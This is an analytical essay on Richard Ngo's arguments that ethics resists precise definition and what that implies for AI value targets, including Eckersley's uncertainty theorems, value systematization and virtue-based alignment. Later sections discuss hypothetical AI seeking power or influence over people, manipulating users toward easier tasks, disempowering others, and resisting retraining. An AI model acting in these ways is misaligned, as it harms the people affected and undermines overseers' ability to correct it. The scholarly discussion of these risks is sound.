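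Decision theory gave Ngo a reason to think that better concepts might also affect the goals of morality. Under causal decision theory, agents consider what their own choices will cause. Under functional decision theory, they consider what follows if their decision procedure, which other agents may share, gives a certain answer. Suppose two identical programs can each pay £10 to give the other £100, and neither can influence the other. If they are selfish and use causal decision theory, both keep their £10. If they are selfish and use functional decision theory, each recognises that its twin will decide the same way, so both pay, as altruists using causal decision theory would, and each gains £90.

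The selfish program now acts like an altruist, through reasoning that resembles the old moral test "what if everyone did that?" Ngo wrote that this made him understand for the first time how moral realism might be coherent. But the program's only goal is still its own money, and it might pay nothing to a stranger whose decision had no connection with its own. Ngo adds, more speculatively, that in some versions of the theory, agents behave as if they were altruistic even towards those who could never repay them. These "updateless" agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their own situation.

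Whether this counts as progress in ethics is debatable. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, separates what one should value from cooperation and compromise, and Ngo's example seems to be about cooperation and compromise. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025), another LessWrong post, replies that the two are hard to distinguish in practice, and gives the example of two AIs that both decide against occupying many star systems, but for different reasons. Dai's distinction still matters in that case, because a change in circumstances could lead one AI to expand and not the other.

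Ngo's best guess was that some discoveries would greatly improve our understanding of rationality, and that others would show that no "complete" understanding is possible, much as the incompleteness theorems did in mathematics. Convergence and completeness are separate matters in ethics too. Everyone might converge on values that leave some dilemmas open, or each person might reach a complete and exact theory that others reject.

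### Trusting principles over cases

Systematizers can accept Ngo's account of where intuitions come from but draw a different conclusion. If evolution produced a jumble of reactions, perhaps people shouldn't reject a good principle because it conflicts with those reactions.

Peter Singer made this argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would refuse to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Singer argued that people evolved an aversion to pushing someone to their death, but not to pulling a switch, because violence was up close for most of human history. He thought this difference had no moral importance, and saw no point in looking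 for a principle that would justify both reactions. Singer therefore drops one of the two conflicting intuitions, whereas Ngo might loosen the theory to keep both.

But Singer needs a way to know that the difference doesn't matter. Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that arguments of this kind rely on an intuition about which features of a case are morally relevant, and that the brain scans add nothing to the argument. Evolution presumably also shaped the conviction that pain is bad, which Singer wants to keep. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in 2012 that natural selection favours concern for relatives and allies, so it is unlikely to explain the principle of impartial concern for everyone, which they credited to reason. *Morality isn't objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a realist who answers more generally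 that evolution made people very clever, and they then worked out the moral truths.

Even if that is correct, a principle of impartiality doesn't determine what is good for the people it covers. Singer defended preference utilitarianism for decades before switching to the hedonic version. The question of what is good for people was one of the two problems that led Ngo to write his essay, and a better account of evolution doesn't answer it.

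*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* adds psychological evidence from studies in which people gave more utilitarian answers when they had longer to think, and fewer under mental strain. The post compares this to people getting more maths problems wrong under strain. But the comparison assumes that the utilitarian answer is the correct one, whereas researchers can mark a maths problem without asking whether the answer feels right. The post also cites patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion, who were much more utilitarian than other people. One could just as easily take that as evidence against utilitarianism.

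Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends systematizing on historical grounds in *Future-proof ethics* (2022). He wants an ethics that won't look monstrous to people who have made more moral progress. People who followed their intuitions and their society's norms once went to lynchings, so he recommends consistently applying a few fundamental principles instead. He favours a modest form of utilitarianism that counts every being capable of pleasure and suffering, and he argues that early utilitarians were ahead of their time.

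Karnofsky's readers raised good objections. James Fitzjames Stephen, also a utilitarian, attacked John Stuart Mill's defence of women's rights. The utilitarians people remember may be famous partly because their causes won. Catholic moral teaching is also highly systematic, which suggests that the choice of principles matters more than how consistently people apply them. Karnofsky himself follows some non-utilitarian rules, such as keeping his word, and uses utilitarianism only where it doesn't conflict with them, such as in deciding where to donate. Unless he has a principle for where those areas end, the scope of his own ethics is arbitrary in the way Ngo expects.

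The most direct defence of simplicity came from the LessWrong reader who said it helped them go "all-in" on altruism. This was apparently Lukas Gloor, since the comment mentions an unfinished series on moral reasoning under anti-realism, and Gloor later completed one. In his comment on *Arguments for moral indefinability*, he compares morality to choosing a career rather than to scientific inquiry, and he doesn't claim that a simple theory is more likely to be true. Someone who dedicates their life to one cause hasn't made a mistake just because others prefer a more varied life, and perhaps the same goes for someone who wants a simple ethics.

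Ngo's reply, that the intuition "suffering is bad" is just as motivating, isn't a good test. A theory on which only suffering matters is about as simple as theories get, so Gloor could keep both the intuition and the simplicity. Simplicity conflicts more obviously with intuitions that this theory ignores, such as the intuition that it would be wrong to painlessly destroy a happy world to prevent a few future headaches. Some people would keep simplicity even then, and Ngo offers no argument that they are confused.

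Gloor also thought that Ngo's view discourages fanaticism but can hide real disagreements and favour the status quo over ideas that nobody has fully developed. He added that people disagree about what "ethics" refers to. It could be a theory of altruism, of cooperation, or of what to do with one's life. Calling all of these indefinable could discourage work on the parts where progress is possible.

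Ngo mentions that ethics could be completed by raising future generations without the intuitions that stand in the way. He calls this a horrifying thought. A systematizer could answer that whether it is horrifying depends on which intuitions would be lost. Many people once felt disgust at marriages between people of different races, and few would now want that disgust back for the sake of a richer set of intuitions.

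### Idealised selves

An anti-realist who wants a precise morality can appeal to idealised reflection. The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act on those extrapolated wishes where they agree, but the proposal gives it much less guidance where they conflict.

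In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Ngo makes two objections to relying on a person's idealised self for moral answers. The first is that there is no canonical idealised version of a person, and different versions could hold very different ethical beliefs. The second is that even if there were only one, relying on it would just shift the problem to that self, who might accept Ngo's arguments and stop wanting a precise morality.

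Dai's list of alternatives shows what is at stake in the first objection. In the third alternative, there are facts about how to turn confused feelings into consistent preferences. In the fourth, there are no such facts, but each person's reflection still converges. In the fifth, reflection doesn't converge, so someone's conclusions might depend on whether they drank a cup of coffee first. In the sixth, there aren't even facts about what is rational. When a reader asked Ngo whether he was trying to move people from the third and fourth to the fifth and sixth, he said yes, if he had to use that classification.

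Gloor later explained in detail why reflection might not converge. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), he imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where people can run simulations of themselves. They could learn, for instance, what they would value if they had started reading Parfit after LessWrong instead of before. But somebody has to decide how the retreat works. Spending years alone might distort a person's judgment, and companions would influence it. The order in which people hear arguments can affect which ones they accept. The retreat also pauses the outside world, which removes the urgency that leads many people to devote themselves to a cause. If different set-ups lead someone to different values, Gloor calls that person's values under-defined. He thinks values can be under-defined to different degrees.

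Ngo's second objection is weaker. An idealised self might accept his arguments, but it might also refute them. Even if it accepted them, a defender could still say that morality is whatever that self concluded, however vague. That would save the definition but lose the precision that was the reason for turning to idealised reflection.

One reader agreed that there are several valid ways to extrapolate a person but didn't see this as a problem. Suppose reflection could lead a woman to devote everything either to preventing suffering or to creating happy lives. Each future self might find the other's world horrifying, but the woman might be content to become either, and whichever she became would be satisfied with the result. The reader concluded that we can just pick one. Any being powerful enough to protect the world from disaster will face moral dilemmas, so someone has to make such choices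 anyway, and the reader thought it better to make them deliberately than by accident.

This is a reasonable way to make a decision, but it concedes Ngo's point, since nothing about the woman makes one endpoint the right one. It also assumes she would find both acceptable. The reader thinks this follows from the definition of coherent extrapolated volition, but a definition can't guarantee that any actual procedure satisfies it. Another reader suggested that each step must consent to its own existence. But a long series of steps could pass that test and still end with someone the original woman would have done anything to avoid becoming.

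In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) also raises the problem of indeterminacy, along with circularity and passivity. The problem of circularity is that if a person's attitudes determine which kind of idealisation counts, those attitudes must be either their present ones or their idealised ones. We can't identify the idealised ones without first choosing a kind of idealisation, and if we can trust the present ones with that choice, it isn't clear why we can't trust them with others. The problem of passivity is that someone who keeps trying to work out what their ideal self would value may never decide what to value. Carlsmith had leaned towards the view he was criticising, but he concluded that it can't provide an authoritative standard of value without some strong empirical assumptions. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can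 choose how much authority to give various kinds of reflection.

Some people don't want to reflect on their values. *Reminder*, a LessWrong post on how much of morality remains unsolved, argues that people who work on AI alignment often picture someone like themselves, who doubts their values and is willing to examine them. Someone with settled convictions might spend a free year in Gloor's retreat rereading the same scripture. Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this problem by working out what such people would conclude if they did reflect, but they may see no reason to accept the conclusions of a self they never wanted to become.

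Ngo told Gloor that reflection is almost always a good way to find out what is best but a bad way to define it. The second claim is convincing. If ten years in the retreat persuaded someone that torturing children was acceptable, most people would conclude that the retreat had gone wrong. A defender could reply that the reflection can't have been ideal, but that reply uses a moral judgment to help decide what counts as ideal, so reflection can't be what defines morality.

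The first half is harder for an anti-realist to explain, because we can discover what is best by reflecting only if there is already an answer to discover. Sometimes there is, as when a man who wants his children to stay on good terms plans to leave them his house jointly, then realises that they will fight over whether to sell it. He has discovered a mistake by the standards of something he already valued. But suppose he also wants to treat them equally and to reward the daughter who gave up her job to care for him, and nothing else he values determines which wish matters more. More thought may lead him to a decision, but it won't uncover a ranking he already had.

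## What follows for the values given to AI

Ngo made one substantial comparison with AI in his essay *Arguments for moral indefinability*. He wrote that thinking about a strict utilitarian, who would push any precise definition of welfare to extremes, "feels remarkably like reasoning about an unsafe AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. He didn't think the resemblance was a coincidence, but he drew no advice for developers from it.

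A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied by outlining a research project on this connection, without trying to answer the questions it raised. The reader suggested that people may be unable to make well-defined judgments about situations that are too unfamiliar to them. Requirements such as consistency and knowledge of the facts might rule out some judgments, while the rest depend on where a person starts. Anyone who wants AI to shape the long-term future well relies on many judgments of this kind, such as whether new sorts of minds are conscious and how much a posthuman civilisation would be worth.

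### Why better specification might not help

Ngo's claim suggests an argument about AI that he didn't spell out:

1. Any value function, meaning a precise rule that gives every outcome a score, ranks some outcomes in a way that people can't accept.
2. A strong maximiser searches a huge range of options and takes the one with the highest score.
3. The search tends to end at an outcome that the function badly overrates.
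4. More careful specification changes which outcomes the function overrates, but some always remain.
5. So more careful specification won't make a value function safe to maximise.

The first step goes beyond moral indefinability as Ngo defines it. His definition allows for a very complicated theory whose conclusions are all acceptable, and an AI's values don't have to be simple. A neural network could store a value function in billions of numbers that nobody could summarise. Ngo does say that any precise account of which preferences matter will have conclusions he finds unacceptable, but he supports this with only a few cases.

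The third step also needs support, because maximising a flawed function can be harmless if the outcome it ranks highest is still a good one. Suppose a function gives 100 points to a large flourishing world, 60 to a crowded drab one and 50 to a small happy one. Most people would reverse the last two, but an AI that can reach the flourishing world will never act on the mistake. The argument therefore needs mistakes at the top of the ranking. Ngo's replacement case is one, since killing everybody and replacing them with happier people can score higher than any outcome that leaves them alive. A wider search also makes such mistakes more likely, because it has more chances to find an outcome that scores highest only because the function overrates it.

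Even then, the mistakes might get milder as the specification improves. For example, a function that slightly overvalues music would lead to too many concerts, which few people would call a catastrophe.

Someone who thinks ethics has a complete and precise answer could still accept the conclusion, because developers might never manage to write that answer down. Moral indefinability is a further reason to accept it, since there may be no such answer to write down.

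### Acting on an unfinished target

Suppose an AI controls the gates on a swollen river. It can open them and flood 40 empty homes, or keep them shut and accept a 10% chance that the river bursts its banks in a town downstream and kills three people. A value function always gives an answer. The expected loss in the town is 0.3 lives, so the AI keeps the gates shut if its function values a life at 100 homes and opens them if it values a life at 150, but nothing about the flood shows which number is right.

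With an incomplete target, the AI might have no view about whether to open the gates. It could ask the engineer on duty, but if the engineer doesn't answer, the gates stay shut, and the townspeople bear the risk because the gates happened to be shut when the question came up.

An AI might be given a vague target, such as "don't destroy people's homes to spare others a small risk". It would then have to decide whether a 10% chance of three deaths is small. Two AIs with slightly different training could give opposite answers without either clearly breaking the rule. If either controlled the gates for years, an observer could work out roughly what threshold it used, even though nobody had chosen it.

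Developers could instead limit the scope of each principle. For example, an AI could have a rule never to deliberately flood a home when fewer than 1,000 people are at risk, and to minimise expected deaths in all other cases. Anyone can check whether it has followed this rule. But one more person in a town of 999 would make the AI open the gates, so the owners of the 40 homes would have a good reason to dispute the headcount.

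### Building in uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a value function that ranks every outcome. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because people's choices between pairs of options reflect the same conflicting principles. A system that still ends up with a complete ranking must violate some of those principles.

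Eckersley started from Arrhenius's impossibility theorems and asked how much uncertainty an AI would need to avoid flatly contradicting any of the conflicting intuitions. One approach is to let the AI be torn between two outcomes, neither ranking one above the other nor treating them as equal. In the cycle of three worlds described earlier, it seems that B (ten people at 101 and a crowd at 1) is better than A (ten people at 100), C (everyone at 2) is better than B, and A is better than C. Leaving only the comparison of A and C open doesn't work, because the other two judgments still imply that C is better than A. Eckersley proved that for any cycle of this kind, the AI must leave at least two comparisons open.

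The other approach uses probabilities. Every possible ranking of the three worlds breaks at least one of the three judgments, so the AI's probabilities of being wrong about them must add up to at least 100%. If it spreads its doubt evenly, it must give each judgment at least a one in three chance of being wrong. If it is 99% sure of two of them, it can be at most 2% sure of the third. In a cycle of *n* judgments, at least one must have a 1/*n* chance or more of being wrong.

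Being torn fits Ngo's claim better than assigning probabilities does, because a probability that A is better than B is most naturally read as being about a correct ranking that nobody has found yet. The theorems also don't force anyone to be uncertain. Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and an AI with his views could rank all three worlds with complete confidence. Eckersley objected that building such an AI would be irresponsible when people disagree so much about which principle to give up.

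An AI that is torn between options still needs some way to act. Eckersley suggested that it could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, but admitted that none of these is ideal. If the AI can assign each option a probability of being best, it could take the most probable one when its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask a person.

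He also conjectured that powerful agents certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of goals. He didn't prove either claim, and the second seems doubtful because an AI that can't decide whether to turn a valley into farms or forest would find control of the valley useful either way.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defended gaps in an AI's preferences for broader reasons. People often have no overall preference between very different options. For example, someone might have none between staying in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. An AI that always ranks such options might steer people towards one before they have formed a preference of their own.

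The usual argument against gaps in an AI's values is that others can exploit them. Suppose an AI has plan A and can't rank plan B against either A or a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B, then B for the worse version of A, and end up with a worse plan than it started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the AI can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

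Gaps in an AI's preferences might even make it safer. An assistant that wants the highest total score across all its tasks has a reason to persuade its user to set easier ones. The paper proposes an AI that has complete preferences about how to do each task but none about which tasks it gets, so it would have no reason to manipulate the user this way. The paper acknowledges that it isn't clear how to build this at scale.

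The paper also moves away from giving an AI a full account of what is good, and recommends that developers and the public agree on standards for each role that AI systems fill. A single score can be fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. A general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, which includes helping people make informed choices without pretending to know which hard choice is best. This would suit the would-be emigrant, although the assistant can still influence the outcome by deciding which facts to mention first.

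### The decision has to go somewhere

The main objection to unfinished targets is that a powerful AI will have to act in hard cases. If people leave a question open, the answer comes from the engineer, from whoever chose the AI's fallback rule or from accidents of its training. One of Ngo's readers on LessWrong concluded that people might as well settle such questions deliberately.

It matters whether people or AIs decide hard cases. An engineer who makes a bad decision about one river can explain it afterwards, and the town can hire someone else. If thousands of AIs share a value function, they may repeat the same mistake on every river. Passing hard cases to people also lets different communities give different answers and change their minds.

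These advantages disappear when the decision is too fast for people to follow or too large to reverse. Human oversight can also become a formality. An engineer who gets 300 queries a night will probably approve most of them without much thought. Eckersley was especially concerned about software whose users don't question it enough.

A powerful AI needs a procedure for hard cases, but the procedure doesn't have to rank every outcome. A hospital can use a lottery to choose between two patients without deciding whose life is worth more. Allan McCay suggested a more restrictive response in *Apples and oranges* (2025), arguing that incommensurable values may limit the kinds of cognitive work AI can do well. Even if he is right, employers may still give AI that work.

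### Whether a loose target stays loose

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo described a process that could undo a deliberate choice to leave an AI's values loosely defined. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to treat them as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone with ordinary moral intuitions may come to care mainly about total welfare, decide that honesty matters only when it promotes welfare, and start lying whenever that is useful.

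Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving the values and goals an agent already has. Utilitarians care much more about simplicity. He worries that AIs might start with a mixture of fairly harmless values and then simplify them into something dangerous. His examples include these:

| Values an AI might learn first | What they might become |
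|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, getting more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what a person would have wanted in some idealised setting |

Ngo says systematization can also be helpful, presumably with the last two examples in mind. But he argued in 2019 that no idealised version of a person is the canonical one, so an AI that reached the fourth result would still have to choose between versions.

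A LessWrong reader asked why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that explains them. The reader argued that the agent might use the fourth as a shortcut but could keep checking the results against the original three. Ngo replied that broader concepts often change the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had a hazy idea that organisms suited their environments, and the theory of evolution showed that this idea didn't quite make sense. Similarly, an agent with two conflicting rules has no well-defined way to choose between them unless it has a system for resolving the conflict. Ngo thinks highly capable minds will probably notice such problems and fix them.

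If so, a capable AI might try to fill the gaps that Eckersley recommends. In 2019 Ngo wanted people to tolerate such gaps, but his later account suggests that an AI may not tolerate them.

An agent could also fill the gaps without simplifying its values. Another reader observed that it could add an exception for each conflict, as chess players learn more and more exceptions to the rules they started with. The reader also noted that educated Westerners seem to systematize morality much more than other people do, so the tendency may have more to do with culture than with intelligence. Ngo agreed that his account was very speculative. He expects AIs to systematize less than humans, partly because human brains have much tighter limits on size and data, and so need to simplify more.

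In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that larger models chose more consistently and that a single utility function fitted their choices better. This suggests that models' preferences become more complete as the models improve, at least when someone makes them choose. It doesn't show that the models' values become simpler, because a utility function can include a separate term for every kind of outcome.

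### Virtues as a target

Ngo made his own proposal in *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), which begins with objections to aligning AI to good consequences, fixed rules or obedience. An AI that pursues good consequences has a reason to seek power, which brings it into conflict with people who have different values, disagree with its methods or don't trust it. Ngo thinks this would happen even if its values were an attempt to specify the moral truth. Fixed rules are safer, but they are often too strict or too lax. For example, one AI that advises a customer to withdraw their savings does little harm, but a million AIs that do so on the same morning could cause a bank run. An obedient AI will help its user harm other people. Ngo thinks that developers' published specifications have mostly combined these three approaches in an ad hoc way.

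Ngo would rather have politicians with integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty than politicians who fit any of those descriptions, and he thinks the same may be true of AIs, though perhaps with different virtues. An AI that follows a rule against lying might still mislead people, whereas an honest one would try to make sure they understood. Virtues also let an AI consider its situation, such as who is giving an instruction and how many other AIs have received it. Ngo expects virtuous AIs to resist attempts to retrain them for harmful purposes, and to find it easier to trust one another. He also thinks people agree more about virtues than about most other values.

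Several readers doubted that this agreement went beyond the words themselves. One asked what a dutiful AI would have a duty to, and whether honour included the kind that leads to killings. Suppose a regulator learns that a bank is close to collapse and needs two days to arrange a rescue. Nearly everyone wants the regulator to be honest, but they would disagree about what honesty requires if a journalist calls on the first day. One reader added that people share many virtues because they have to live and work together, so powerful AI might weaken the agreement by making people less dependent on one another.

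If moral indefinability is true, however, vagueness isn't a decisive objection to virtues, because any attempt to remove it would create new problems. But vagueness gives the AI more freedom to decide what a virtue requires, and one reader worried that the AI could use this freedom to justify aggression, for instance by concluding that an opponent who broke a promise deserves punishment. Ngo admits that this freedom makes it harder to tell whether alignment has worked, but replies that this will be increasingly true of AI in general. That is still no reason to choose a target that makes the problem worse.

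The same reader argued that if developers could reliably give an AI the virtues they intended, they could probably give it human values directly. That may not follow, since people teach children and even dogs to behave well without being able to describe human values as a whole. But the resistance to retraining that Ngo counts as a benefit would be a serious problem if the first attempt went wrong, because the AI might defend a distorted version of honesty as firmly as the intended one.

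### Judgment and rules in current practice

Some developers already rely heavily on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. By good values it means real care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a "fixed set of 'correct' values". A Lawfare article describes the constitution as a manifesto for virtue ethics in the tradition of Aristotle, and a reader of Ngo's post made a similar comparison. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, also relies on judgment in cases its instructions don't cover.

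Anthropic's reasons are mainly about how models learn, and don't depend on the limits of moral theory. Its previous constitution was a list of separate principles, but the company now thinks models need to understand the reasons behind them to handle new situations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic explained that a rule such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional could teach Claude to care more about following rules than about helping people.

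Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, and for now it ranks safety above ethics. Claude therefore follows different principles in different situations, but the dividing line isn't obviously arbitrary in Ngo's sense. Anthropic says that clear rules make most sense when errors would be so serious that people need to predict and evaluate what the model does, when its judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage others to manipulate it. Those reasons are principled, although they don't settle how serious an error must be before a rule should replace judgment.
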